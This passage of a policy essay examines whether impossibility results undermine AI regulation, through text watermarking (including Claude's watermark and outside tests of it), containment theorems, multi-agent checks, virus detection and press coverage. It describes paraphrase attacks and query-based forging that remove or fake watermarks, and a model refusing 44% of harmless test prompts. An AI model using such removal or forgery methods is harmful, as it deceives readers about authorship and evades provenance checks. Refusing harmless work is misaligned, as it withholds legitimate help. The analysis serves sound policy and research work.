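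The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calls watermarking schemes for AI output "unlikely to work", because most so far have been easy to remove and future ones will probably have similar problems. A watermark in a text's choice of words has to survive rewording by someone who knows about it, perhaps using a weaker AI that adds no watermark. EFF considers signed metadata for camera images more workable than watermarks for AI images, because publishers want to keep a mark that helps show their pictures are real. It accepts that watermarks may help people understand reshared content when nobody means to deceive. EFF does not claim that robust watermarks are impossible, but it sees no strong reason to expect research on them to succeed and some good reasons to expect it to fail.

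The boldest claim is the title of an essay by the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026), *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*. Goedecke explains that an image contains noise that people can't see, so software can hide a mark there. Text has very little such noise, so a mark must be in the choice of words or in unusual characters, and anyone can reword the text or replace the characters. His argument resembles an informal version of Zhang and colleagues' theorem, but he doesn't cite it and reasons only from how the watermarks work.

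Goedecke also expected companies to offer a free public checker, which would let people keep editing a text until the watermark disappeared. But by late November 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had opened its text detector to the public. Goedecke grants that watermarking has several partial solutions, but he doesn't explain why a partial solution would be useless.

### The futility argument

None of these writers sets the argument out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

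1. People who want to deceive others can remove an AI mark or use a model that doesn't add one.
2. A marking rule is worth having only if it stops those people.
3. So a marking rule is not worth having.

The premise that deceivers can escape the mark is largely true of text. OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain in October 2026 and published its own tests. According to Search Engine Journal, the detector caught about 92% of unaltered 400-token passages, 66% after a tenth of the words were replaced with synonyms, and 17% after a quarter were replaced. Search Engine Journal also reports that a paraphrasing attack from 2025 defeated seven other watermarks almost completely, at a cost of $0.88 per million tokens. That price won't deter anyone who runs a network of fake accounts.

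Mustafa Ocal, who researches AI detection, disagrees. He told FIU News in *Will Claude's new AI "watermark" keep us all honest?* that removing a watermark from a long text would be very hard, because nobody outside the company knows which words carry it. But people who reword most of a text don't need to know that. Light editing is less likely to work on a report than on an email, though, because a long text can lose many marked words and still have enough left to be detected.

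Both laws allow for this weakness. A company that uses the best available watermark can comply even if an expert can remove it, and if robust marks aren't feasible for some kind of content, the law requires less. The Code comes closer to demanding the impossible, because it says a mark should survive everyday handling, including paraphrasing and translation. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that paraphrasing greatly weakens this kind of text watermark and that translation removes it. A signatory could therefore use the best available watermark and still fall short of the Code. But the Code is voluntary and can't make the Act stricter.

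The premise that a rule must stop determined deceivers is much weaker. Shops attach security tags to clothes even though a thief with the right tool can remove them. Suppose that of every 100 people who pass off AI text as their own, 80 paste it unchanged and 20 replace a quarter of the words. At OpenAI's detection rates for 400-token passages, the detector would catch about 77 of the 100. If half of the 100 replaced words, it would catch about 55.

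Nobody seems to have published how many users remove watermarks. Most probably don't try, because they can't see the mark and many have nothing to hide, but some clearly want to. After Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark text from its Claude models, a tool advertised as removing the mark collected more than 10,000 stars within a week on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stars are bookmarks, so they don't show how many people used the tool, and Nemecek and colleagues note that nobody had published evidence that it worked.

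A company that marks its output voluntarily may lose customers to competitors that don't. A mandate reduces this disadvantage because it applies to all companies. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. In a company survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users had said they would use the service less if it watermarked their text.

An opponent can accept all of this and still object that the marks will mostly end up on honest people's text, because fraudsters and propagandists will remove them or use unmarked models. EFF adds that governments running disinformation campaigns can build their own AI and are unlikely to watermark it. If people start treating a missing mark as a sign of human authorship, the rule could make deception easier.

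This is the best reply to the defence of marking, but its strength depends on what the marks are for. It is hard to answer if a lawmaker promises that watermarks will stop election propaganda, but it matters much less if the aim is to keep AI text out of training data or to catch students who paste in an essay without thinking.

The danger of a missing mark also depends on what people believe. Suppose that AI writes half of the posts in a political argument and that every propagandist avoids the marks, so no post carries one. A reader who knows that the missing marks prove nothing is no worse off than before, but a reader who concludes that people wrote all the posts is wrong about half of them. Lisinska and Castro predict that viewers will make this mistake on social media, though they cite no evidence of how often it happens. The risk is greater with visible labels than with hidden text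 marks, which ordinary readers can't check for.

### Objections that need no theorem

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more serious problem for marking rules than any theorem. Developers usually add a text watermark at the step where the model picks its next word, so somebody who runs the model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Article 50 has no exemption for open-source systems, but regulators would struggle to enforce it against individuals who have already downloaded one. Goedecke argues that the unmarked model doesn't even have to be very good, because a small one can reword what a better, marked model wrote. A theorem about watermarks adds little to this problem, which depends on what models are available and how well governments can enforce the law.

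False accusations are a problem even if nobody tries to cheat. OpenAI aims for its detector to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honestly written essays would flag about 100. People can also forge some watermarks. In a 2024 study from ETH Zurich, researchers learned to imitate or remove a model's watermark by querying the model, for less than $50 and with an average success rate above 80%, according to Search Engine Journal. Someone could use such a method to put an AI watermark on another person's work, although the study did not test Claude's watermark.

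Someone wrongly flagged by a detector may have no way to challenge the result. Simon Cole, a criminologist who studies forensic science, raises this concern in *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026), an article in the student newspaper New University. Anthropic and OpenAI let only approved organisations use their detectors, so the accused can't repeat the test. Cole thinks courts could still use watermark evidence, but only if they also had independent evidence of the detector's accuracy.

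Opening the detectors to everyone would help the accused, but it would also help people who want to edit a text until it passes. EFF describes this dilemma and also raises a privacy concern. If only the company has the detector, anyone who wants to check a private message has to send it to the company. Lawmakers could reduce both problems without giving everyone access, for example by letting an independent laboratory run the tests. *Watermarking* (2026), a proposal for auditing compliance with Article 50, would set separate limits on how often a detector wrongly attributes a text to a company's model and how often it wrongly clears one. A single accuracy figure could hide a high rate of false accusations.

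### The dispute over Claude's watermark

Anthropic set off the largest public argument so far about text watermarks when it announced that every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026 would mark its text, anywhere in the world, and that users could not switch the mark off. The company first published a help page that didn't explain the method, then explained it on 14 August in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

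When Claude writes about cold weather, two words may fit equally well next, such as "overcast" and "grey". Normally a random number decides between them. The watermark, a version of Google's SynthID-Text, replaces that number with one that depends on a secret key and the preceding few words. Software with the key can then look for the pattern, as with green and red words.

Anthropic conceded most of the limitations its critics could have proved. Its watermark works poorly on short passages and is sparse in factual text and code, where the model often has only one right choice. A complete rewrite removes it. Detecting the watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved, not that it wrote the text. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* observes that the scheme is narrower than some of the coverage suggested. Anthropic never claimed to have a strong watermark, so a proof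 that strong watermarks are impossible would not contradict it.

Many critics were more worried about the quality of the writing. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), John Gruber accused Anthropic of planning to "adulterate and corrupt the semantics" of Claude's text. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* complained that AI companies treat words as interchangeable. "Overcast" and "grey" don't mean quite the same thing, but an unmarked model also chooses between them at random, so this is mainly an objection to how language models write.

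That answer works only if the watermark leaves the odds of each word unchanged. SynthID-Text has one setting that does this for any single response, and another that shifts the odds to make the mark easier to detect. Anthropic's description fits the first setting, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that the company hasn't disclosed its configuration.

Writers also objected that their own work could end up with an AI mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gave the example of a press release that a person drafts and Claude cleans up. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, argued that Claude marks the kind of editing that the AI Act exempts. Anthropic's explanation, published a day later, partly answers this objection. The mark is only in words that Claude chooses, so correcting a few commas will usually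 leave too little of it for a detector to find.

Translation is a better example for the critics. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the text carries the mark, even though the Commission's guidelines say that translations don't need one. If a novelist translates her own book with Claude, a detector could flag the whole translation. That result would correctly show that Claude was involved, but a publisher would be wrong to take it as proof that she hadn't written the book.

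Some users feared that the watermark secretly identifies them. Anthropic denies this, and the published version of SynthID-Text carries no information about users. But a company could give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by checking which key matches. According to Nemecek and colleagues, nobody outside the company can test whether it does this, so confirming either the fear or the denial would require an audit of the keys.

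They also noticed that users were making two incompatible complaints, that anyone could easily remove the mark and that nobody could escape it. The evidence supports neither complaint as stated, because the mark usually survives light editing but not a thorough rewrite.

Nobody outside Anthropic can switch off Claude's watermark for comparison, so Nemecek and colleagues tested the complaints about quality by running the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open models. Each model answered 500 questions once with the watermark and twice without it, using a different random seed for the second unmarked answer. An AI judge called most pairs of marked and unmarked answers a tie and otherwise showed almost no preference. On the researchers' measures, the watermark affected prose no more than changing the seed did.

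On 364 programming problems, one model's code passed its tests 61.4% of the time without a watermark and 61.8% with one. The other model's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%. So the claim that a watermark inevitably ruins code has little support, although a loss of three percentage points could matter to some programmers.

The detector did much worse than the quality complaints would suggest. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 39% of marked prose passages of 200 tokens and 56% to 59% of those of 400 tokens. On code it was barely better than guessing. OpenAI reports much higher rates for textGrain, about 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, but these are its own figures for subjects that allow a flexible choice of words. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector, and a trained one might have done better. They see the failure on code as a problem for companies that must make their output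 detectable. If the Commission's guidelines exclude source code, as Search Engine Journal reports, the legal problem is smaller than they suggest.

In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for a watermark in Claude without the key. He began with a published test in which a model copies a short sentence and finishes it with one of four words, such as four fruit names. If the model has a watermark, the characters just before the choice should bias that choice in the same way across many different sentences. Claude Fable 5.1 showed no such pattern in any of ten versions of the test, although Anthropic says it carries the watermark.

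An experiment on an open model suggested a reason. SynthID-Text doesn't mark a word if the few tokens just before it have already appeared together earlier in the text. If the software also counts tokens in the user's prompt, a sentence the model copies from the prompt will carry no mark at the point the test measures, even though the rest of the model's writing does.

Desyatirikov therefore gave the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and had it write the number without spaces before choosing a fruit. How often Fable chose its favourite fruit now varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit. The variation was 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. The result was still inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some digits more often than others. An open model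 with no watermark also varied by 59 points in a similar test, so a large variation alone doesn't prove that a model has a watermark.

Desyatirikov tested the two comparison models again on 8 November, after Anthropic had listed them as marked. The variation for Sonnet 5 had risen from 12 points to 47, with a pattern much like Fable's and no refusals. This is stronger evidence than the first result, because it compares the same model before and after marking. Haiku 4.5 hardly changed. He doesn't explain why, but it may be because Anthropic extended the watermark to Haiku 4.5 only on 16 November, as New University reports. He considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's pattern. His tests don't measure how reliably Anthropic's detector works or how much editing the mark survives.

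By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. Six of the older ones may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. The detector was still in private preview for approved organisations, so most people could not check a text for the mark. Stellman (2026) had complained about this in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

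Nemecek and colleagues consider this lack of outside checks a more serious problem than the flaws in the watermark itself. They want companies to release matching samples of marked and unmarked output, disclose whether they switch the watermark off for predictable text, and let accredited auditors examine how they manage the keys. Lawmakers could require all of this even though a determined cheat can remove the watermark.

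## How one impossibility claim supports opposite policies

Someone who accepts that no check can guarantee that an advanced AI is safe might demand a ban on building it, or might oppose any law that requires checks. Each conclusion needs two more premises.

| | Argument for a ban | Argument against regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared premise | No check can guarantee that an advanced AI is safe | No check can guarantee that an advanced AI is safe |
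| Added standard | Nobody should build a possibly catastrophic system without a guarantee | A rule that cannot guarantee safety is worthless |
| Added prediction | Governments can stop people from building it | People will build it whatever governments do |
| Conclusion | Governments should ban it | Governments should not regulate it |

Although the two predictions contradict each other, someone could hold both standards at once, believing that only a guarantee would make advanced AI acceptable and that rules without a guarantee are worthless. Tam Hunt comes close to this in Scientific American, where he uses Yampolskiy's claim that AI cannot be controlled both to demand a global pause and to criticise existing efforts at safer AI. A lobbyist who wanted neither a pause nor a safety law could quote Hunt's criticism and leave out his call for a pause.

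Both standards treat anything short of a guarantee as a failure. If partial protection has value, the shared premise matters much less. Suppose ten companies will each release one model, and each model has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 18%. Compulsory tests that caught half of the dangerous models would reduce it to about 10%, or to 14% if only five of the companies obeyed the law. Because the companies will build the models anyway, the tests are useful even without a guarantee.

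An opponent could reply that imperfect tests create false confidence. If the tests led the companies to release twice as many models, the chance of a disaster would return to 18%. This objection is serious, but it is about how companies behave, so supporting it would require evidence about companies rather than computability theory.

The prediction that people will build advanced AI regardless is about economics and politics. The Batch's *Watermarking is a No-Go*, a newsletter column from the early days of ChatGPT, makes a similar prediction about watermarks without citing a theorem. It argues that a company that marked its output would be at a disadvantage, and that if one country required marks, competition would lead providers elsewhere to ignore the law. The column was only partly right. People can still run open models that add no mark, but Anthropic now marks text from its new models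 worldwide, not only in the EU.

A ban on superintelligence might be easier to enforce than a watermark rule, since training a leading model takes far more chips than running a small model that doesn't watermark its output. But a government that expected superintelligence to bring military dominance would have a much stronger motive to cheat, which might make the ban harder to enforce.

### Agents that check one another

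Other researchers draw on similar theorems but support neither a ban nor deregulation. Melo and colleagues, for instance, would restrict AI to designs that people can verify. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a separate filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt, so developers can't align a system by keeping its judgement separate from its intelligence.

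Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) make a more unusual proposal in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a PNAS Nexus paper whose senior author is Hector Zenil of King's College London. They argue from the work of Gödel and Turing that any AI general enough to match human abilities will behave in ways that nobody can fully predict or control, and they call attempts to enforce uniform alignment "futile". They propose instead that designers give AI agents deliberately different objectives, so that if one became dangerous, the others would oppose it. One agent might maximise overall welfare, while others follow fixed rules, seek the truth or look for novelty.

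The first step has the same gap as the argument from the containment theorem, because a program that can run any other program may still be isolated from anything it could harm.

To test the proposal, the researchers ran ten debates on ethical subjects, such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth's resources, in two set-ups. In one, well-known chatbots debated one another and a human expert who tried to provoke them. In the other, the debaters were open models, two of which, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, were told to argue for contrarian or extreme positions. The debaters took turns, and each debate ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row or 45 minutes. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments.

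They scored each comment for the stability of the agent's opinion. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), 40% of the score depended on how closely the comment's meaning matched the recent conversation, 30% on how little its emotional tone had changed since the agent's last comment, and 30% on how little its complexity had changed. When the score fell below a threshold, they counted a change of opinion. This is a rough measure, because an agent can raise a new point in a different tone without changing its mind.

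The commercial chatbots rarely changed their opinions by this measure, and their comments formed at most five clusters of similar meaning. The open models changed their opinions often, mostly under the influence of the two provocateurs, and their comments formed more than 12 clusters. King's College London says in a press release, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), that the commercial chatbots were hard to push into harmful positions, but that the same rigidity made them harder to correct if they were already off course. It describes the open models as a more resilient group, less likely to settle on a single opinion that might be harmful.

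The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of openness, because the two set-ups used different models and different provocateurs. In the earlier version, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say the open models probably varied more because they faced two provocateurs instead of one. The "proprietary" group also included Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download.

A bigger problem is that the researchers measured how varied the agents' opinions were, not whether the agents prevented harm. The provocateurs argued for extreme positions, and two of the open models often agreed with them. So the results support the idea that a subversive agent can lead others astray at least as strongly as the idea that well-behaved agents can correct a harmful one. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that varied open models need governance to reduce the risk of misalignment.

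The 2025 version also claims that the probability of *all* agents becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows, if their objectives are unrelated. With ten independent agents that each have a 10% chance of becoming harmful, that probability is one in ten billion. But the probability that *at least one* becomes harmful is 65%, and it rises with each added agent. The proposal therefore works only if the other agents can stop a harmful one in time. Agents trained on similar data may also become harmful together, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suggest that shared biases in the training data may explain why the chatbots were so alike.

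The mathematics also gives no reason to prefer a mixed population over a single controlled system. The researchers offer a proof that no algorithm can determine in general whether agents' behaviour will converge, so nobody could guarantee that a mixed population would stay balanced either. They write that the same uncomputability will let humans or allied AIs counteract harmful actions. This doesn't follow, because an agent that its enemies can't predict may be just as unpredictable to its allies.

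They disagree with Yampolskiy mainly about the source of the danger. They think AI is unlikely to develop its own intention to harm people, and that the primary risk is human misuse. If they are right, a harmful agent might be no more powerful than the agents opposing it, and a mixed population could plausibly contain it. Yampolskiy expects a superintelligence so far ahead of everyone else that no group could restrain it. Theorems about undecidability do not settle this disagreement.

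### Cohen's theorem and antivirus software

Computer security has an older case for testing both the argument for a ban and the argument against regulation. Fred Cohen proved that perfect virus detection is impossible in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), and published the proof with his experiments in *Computer Viruses* (1987). He called a program a virus if it can infect others, which means changing them so that they contain a copy of it, though the copy may differ from the original. Like the halting problem proof, his proof uses a program that runs the supposedly perfect detector on its own code, then infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as "not a virus".

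Later results were also negative. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a blog post, pairs Cohen's theorem with a proof that some viruses are undetectable. Such a virus keeps rewriting itself, and no error-free program can recognise all its forms. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur, two of whom work for a security company, list other undecidable problems in analysing malicious software, including detecting behaviour that starts only after a trigger.

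If the argument for a ban were applied to computer viruses, people would have to stop sharing software and data, because nobody can guarantee that someone else's program is virus-free. Cohen considered this policy, which he called isolationism, and concluded that it was the only provably safe one at the time but usually unacceptable, because people want to benefit from one another's work.

The argument against regulation would also imply that virus scanners are pointless, since people will keep writing viruses and no scanner will catch them all. Cohen didn't accept this either, and suggested tolerating some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others. For example, a detector could raise an alarm when a program did something rare in normal use. An attacker who knew the alarm's threshold could stay below it, but the virus would then have to spread more slowly.

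Some of his remedies didn't require anyone to recognise a virus. He measured sharing on computers running Unix and found that a few users accounted for most of it. He suggested simple changes, such as having administrators use separate accounts for their ordinary work. He expected such changes to slow an attack by several orders of magnitude without making the computers less useful.

The antivirus industry took a similar middle course. Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that vendors balance false alarms, which annoy customers, against missed viruses. Evans also points out that security software can change how a suspicious program runs without deciding whether it is a virus. For instance, it can redirect everything the program writes to temporary copies of the user's files. This prevents a lasting infection, but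 it also prevents useful changes.

Evans sees no theoretical reason why software that watches programs and blocks malicious behaviour could not be perfect. The difficulty is defining "malicious" precisely enough. Cohen had already met this problem. By his definition, a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) counts as a virus if it compiles a new version of itself.

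Lawmakers and businesses acted against computer viruses without having a perfect detector. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 made it a crime to modify programs or data without authorisation, and a court jailed the virus writer Christopher Pile under it in 1995. The payment card industry's security standard requires businesses to use anti-malware software, although no such software catches everything.

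In five experiments on a Unix computer, Cohen's virus gained full control in under an hour each time, and once in under five minutes. The administrators at first responded by banning all further security experiments, including the planned addition of records that could have helped trace viruses. Cohen objected that such a ban blocks only legitimate work, because people who intend harm will ignore it.

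That objection is strong when anyone with a computer account can do the damage. Cohen's first virus, for example, took eight hours to write. The objection is weaker against a ban on training very large AI models, because a government can deny chips to dishonest developers as well as honest ones. But Cohen's complaint about the lost records still matters for AI, because a ban that also stopped researchers from studying dangerous behaviour in existing models could delay better safeguards.

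Cohen's work is also a warning to people who want to restrict AI to verifiable designs. Engineers could already build provably correct protection, he wrote, but its value depended on whether the security policy covered the attack. Many secure systems followed a policy meant to keep secret information from people without clearance. Cohen demonstrated a virus on a computer with such a policy, and it spread from a lower security level to a higher one without breaking any rules. A proof that an AI obeys its specification would likewise not help against a danger that nobody had thought to specify.

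The history of computer viruses shows that protection can be useful without a guarantee. But one missed virus rarely does irreversible damage, because somebody usually notices it, vendors add it to their scanners, and the owner restores the files from a backup. That history therefore doesn't refute the claim that nobody should build a superintelligence without a guarantee.

As an exception, Cohen imagined a disease that infects every animal it reaches, has no detectable effects at first, and then kills all its victims at the same moment. He thought a computer virus of this kind could stop most computer use for a significant period. Campaigners fear that a superintelligence would likewise behave well until nobody could stop it.

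The comparison fails in two other ways, both of which make the case for a ban stronger for superintelligence than it was for shared software. Virus writers are no cleverer on average than the people who write scanners, whereas a superintelligence would be much cleverer than its examiners. Isolationism would have required people to give up sharing that they relied on every day, whereas a ban on superintelligence would deprive them only of benefits they don't yet have.

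### Whether a ban needs a detector

To enforce a ban on superintelligence, governments need some way to detect violations. If detecting them meant judging what an arbitrary program would do, the undecidability theorems would limit the ban as much as they limit safety tests.

Counting chips avoids this problem. Rice's theorem is about what programs compute, and the number of chips in a building doesn't depend on the programs they run. Suppose an inspector finds 1,000 chips that can each perform at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Together they can perform at most about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 days, whatever software they run. If the law banned training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, this site would need more than three years to reach the limit.

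An inspector could still overlook a hidden data centre or accept a false inventory. These are ordinary detection failures, and no theorem determines how common they would be.

However, an inspector can't tell from the number of chips what they are being used for. The same chips could train a general AI or a model that only predicts how proteins fold, and Yampolskiy's ban would allow the second. The undecidability theorems don't prevent an inspector from checking the code and training data for a particular run if the developer shares them. But a dishonest developer could try to disguise the run, possibly using cryptography. A limit on operations also becomes less strict as training methods improve. If a new method needs only a tenth of the computation, a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations will allow models that used to need 10<sup>27</sup>.

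Supporters of safety rules can also choose requirements that are easy to check. A law could require a developer to run certain tests, store its model's weights securely or report accidents within three days. An inspector could check compliance without predicting what the model will do. So the theorems favour neither a ban nor regulation. A ban does have the advantage of preventing harm from models that might pass every required test and still be dangerous.

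Governments can't guarantee that everyone will obey a ban on AI development. A campaigner who rejects safety tests because they provide no guarantee should reject the ban for the same reason. The campaigner could reply that even an imperfect ban would leave less risk than allowing development. That may well be true, but the campaigner is then comparing risks instead of demanding a guarantee, and supporters of testing can argue that their tests reduce risk too.

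### Liability law and voluntary standards

The argument against regulation has a similar problem if its supporters want an alternative. If a rule is worth having only when it comes with a guarantee, a voluntary standard, such as the metadata that Lisinska and Castro recommend, is no better than a compulsory one. It has the same technical limits, and companies can ignore it.

Someone could still prefer voluntary standards because they cost less or are easier to update, but these reasons would be just as good if perfect watermarks existed.

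The undecidability theorems don't rule out liability law, because a court decides after the event whether a particular system harmed a particular person, and doesn't need a method that gives the right answer about every possible program. But liability doesn't guarantee safety either. Some developers will risk a lawsuit, and some won't have enough money to pay for the damage. Someone who supports liability because it deters some carelessness has accepted that partial protection is worth having, so they need a reason to oppose compulsory tests other than that tests can't guarantee safety.

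Liability also depends partly on tests. In a negligence case, the tests a developer ran before release are some of the best evidence of whether it took reasonable care. If such tests were worthless, courts would find it much harder to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

For most accidents, compensation after the event is a reasonable remedy, and the prospect of paying it gives developers a reason to be careful. It is much less useful against the disaster that campaigners for a ban fear most, because no company could pay for the deaths of billions of people, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. A legislator who takes that possibility seriously has to rely mainly on measures that work before the harm occurs, such as bans, licences and tests, even though none of them is guaranteed to work.

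## How journalists have reported impossibility proofs

Few voters or legislators will read a proof about Turing machines, so most depend on someone else's summary. A summary can easily distort an impossibility theorem, because leaving out one word can change what is said to be impossible. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) write in *Impossibility Results in AI* that such theorems rule out solving a problem "as described in the claim", so a news report can be wrong if it describes even a slightly different problem.

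### The containment paper

When the containment paper came out in 2021, the Max Planck Society gave its press release the headline "We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines". The headline omits that the theorem concerns only control that never blocks a harmless action. The paper's own title had already overstated the result just as broadly.

The argument was still circulating in November 2026, when the OpEdNews opinion piece *Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment* explained it to general readers. The writer names no paper but mentions ten years of scrutiny since the result first appeared, which fits the 2016 preprint of the containment paper.

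The piece starts with a true claim, that a "universal safety checker" is provably impossible. In the next sentence the writer drops the word "universal" and says that checking for alignment in advance "simply cannot be done". Two paragraphs later, the writer describes Turing's result as "a proof that alignment is impossible". These are three different claims, because a developer might check one system without having a method that works for all of them, or build an aligned system that nobody can check. The writer even gives examples of programs that anyone can check. One prints the digits of 10 divided by 2 and obviously halts, and another prints the digits of 10 divided by 3 and doesn't.

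The writer also compares the task to squaring the circle. The comparison may be more apt than the writer intended, because squaring the circle is impossible only if you are limited to a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Greek geometers did it using other curves.

To the writer's credit, the piece includes the obvious objection that nobody has a guarantee for banking or car software either. The reply is that a rogue AI could ruin the whole world, for instance by hacking the American and Chinese militaries at once.

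### "No proof that AI can be controlled"

In February 2024 the publisher Taylor & Francis issued a press release about Yampolskiy's forthcoming book. The science news site SciTechDaily ran it as *Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2024), with the publisher's name in the byline but no mention that the publisher was selling the book. Yampolskiy is the only person quoted. The only dissent on the page comes from two readers, who suggest in the comments that people could delete a misbehaving AI or switch it off.

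The second half of the headline, "There Is No Proof That AI Can Be Controlled", is a fair summary of what Yampolskiy found when he reviewed the literature. But the press release opens with the much stronger claim that there is no current *evidence* that AI can be controlled safely. A thousand trials in which a model obeyed an order to shut down would be some evidence of control, though not proof. Later, Yampolskiy says of a safe design for superintelligence that "no such design is possible", so the press release repeats the inconsistency in his 2022 paper. It also mentions no theorem, so readers have no assumptions to examine.

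Yampolskiy's phrase "an almost guaranteed event" is particularly easy to misread. It appears under a headline about existential catastrophe, and he says the event could cause one. Only a later quotation makes clear that he means the development of superintelligence, not the catastrophe.

The article is also inconsistent about what Yampolskiy wants. A picture caption credited to SciTechDaily describes "a call for a halt in AI development until safety can be assured", which matches the opening sentence. Near the end, however, he recommends only considering limited moratoriums and partial bans.

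Berlinski had covered the same research in 2023 in *Is the AI control problem insoluble?*, for which she interviewed him. She reports his view that the problem is "inherently and formally insoluble", which is more than his paper establishes. But she also reports that he told her he might be wrong, and she explains that she lacks the experience to judge and is relying on his intuitions. Readers therefore learn that they are getting an expert's opinion, which describes his case better than "proof" does.

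### A theorem from 1953 as news in 2026

In early October 2026 the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна (RBC-Ukraine) reported that two mathematical limits prevent anyone from making AI 100% predictable and safe. The headline of its Russian version, which begins *8 квадриллионов лет на проверку*, leaves out the "100%" and translates as "8 quadrillion years to check: scientists have proved the impossibility of safe AI". Another Ukrainian site published the same figures under the headline *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically"). Both outlets credit a study in the Transactions of the American Mathematical Society, but neither gives the study's author, title or date.

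Rice published his theorem in that journal in 1953, so the "study" is probably his paper. Both articles date the theorem to 1953 but don't connect it with the study, so a reader would naturally assume that the study was new. Neither article describes a mathematical result later than 1996. If the study is Rice's, the headlines present a 73-year-old proof as news.

The articles also discuss AI alignment and a quantum algorithm from 1996, so Rice can't be their only source. Much of the material must come from something more recent that neither outlet names.

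A month earlier, the same agency had treated the theorem as old. РБК-Україна's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence"), which InternetUA reposted on 7 September (*Межа суперінтелекту*, 2026), credits the science site Futura. Its headline includes the phrase "century-old formula", and the article dates Turing's work to 1936 and Rice's theorem to 1951, the year of his doctoral thesis. Its main conclusion, that AI can never become all-powerful, is also much more comforting. But a machine doesn't have to solve the halting problem to become far more capable than people, who have no general method for solving it either.

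The 8 quadrillion years in the October headline is how long a computer would take to find a courier's shortest route through 30 cities by trying every possible order, at a billion orders per second. The figure has nothing to do with checking AI. A faster method, published in 1962, reuses the best partial routes and needs about a trillion steps for 30 cities, so the same computer could finish in roughly 16 minutes. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a much larger case, a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. In 2004 researchers proved that no shorter route existed, using the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

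The only calculation about AI safety in the October articles is that six safety parameters with ten settings each have a million combinations. A computer checking a billion per second would finish in a thousandth of a second. Both articles point out that real systems have many more parameters, and with 20 the search would take more than 3,000 years. But as with the courier, trying every combination may not be the best method.

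Both articles also claim that unlimited computing power would not remove either limit. That is true of Rice's theorem, but the other limit is a lack of time, which unlimited computing power would remove.

Both articles correctly report that, by Rice's theorem, no program can check *arbitrary* code. They then conclude that nobody can prove that an AI will always behave safely, as if the theorem applied to each AI separately. They also say that scientists have given up on proving safety mathematically, but Melo and colleagues still want developers to build AI from proven components.

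A computer science professor who teaches both limits describes them more carefully in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025). He writes that good tools can now often solve or approximate practical cases of problems like the courier's, so a proof that such a problem is hard in general is a reason to try other approaches, not to give up. On Rice's theorem, he writes that people can't understand programs "in general" but did know how most well-designed programs worked. He thinks neural networks are different because people mostly have to judge them by their inputs and outputs. The Ukrainian reports could have made a stronger case with this difference than with the theorem.

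*The Impossible Guarantee*, an English-language blog post on thesythesis.ai, says that "a Nature paper just proved" that verifying AI alignment is impossible, then immediately dates the theorem to 1953. The description fits Melo and colleagues' 2025 paper, which appeared in Scientific Reports, another journal from Nature's publisher. The post concludes that "authorization beats alignment as a product strategy", which is not the lesson Melo and colleagues drew.

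### "Impossible" watermarks

A Fox News Digital story from 2023 about watermarks, republished as Mammoth Times' *Studies find it 'impossible' to create any 'reliable' AI watermarks*, is a clearer case of a headline that its own article doesn't support. The full headline ends with a third quotation, "'Very sophisticated' problem". The three quoted phrases come from remarks about three different things:

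- Michael Wilkowski, an executive at a company that makes compliance software for banks, said it was "nearly impossible" to discover whether something was AI-generated. He was talking about detection in general, and he said "nearly".
- Researchers at the University of Maryland said that "we don't have any reliable watermarking at this point". They were describing the watermarks of 2023.
- Wilkowski used "very sophisticated" while discussing how to spot irregularities such as suspicious bank transfers.

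The story does cite one proof, by researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Carnegie Mellon University. They studied an attack that adds noise to an image to destroy the watermark, then reconstructs the picture. They concluded that the attack can remove "any invisible watermark from images". The headline omits "invisible" and "images", so it seems to include visible labels and watermarks in text.

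The story also makes the opposite mistake by explaining "provably removable" as applying to any example the researchers "came across", which would describe an experiment. A proof also covers examples nobody has come across, as long as they meet its assumptions.

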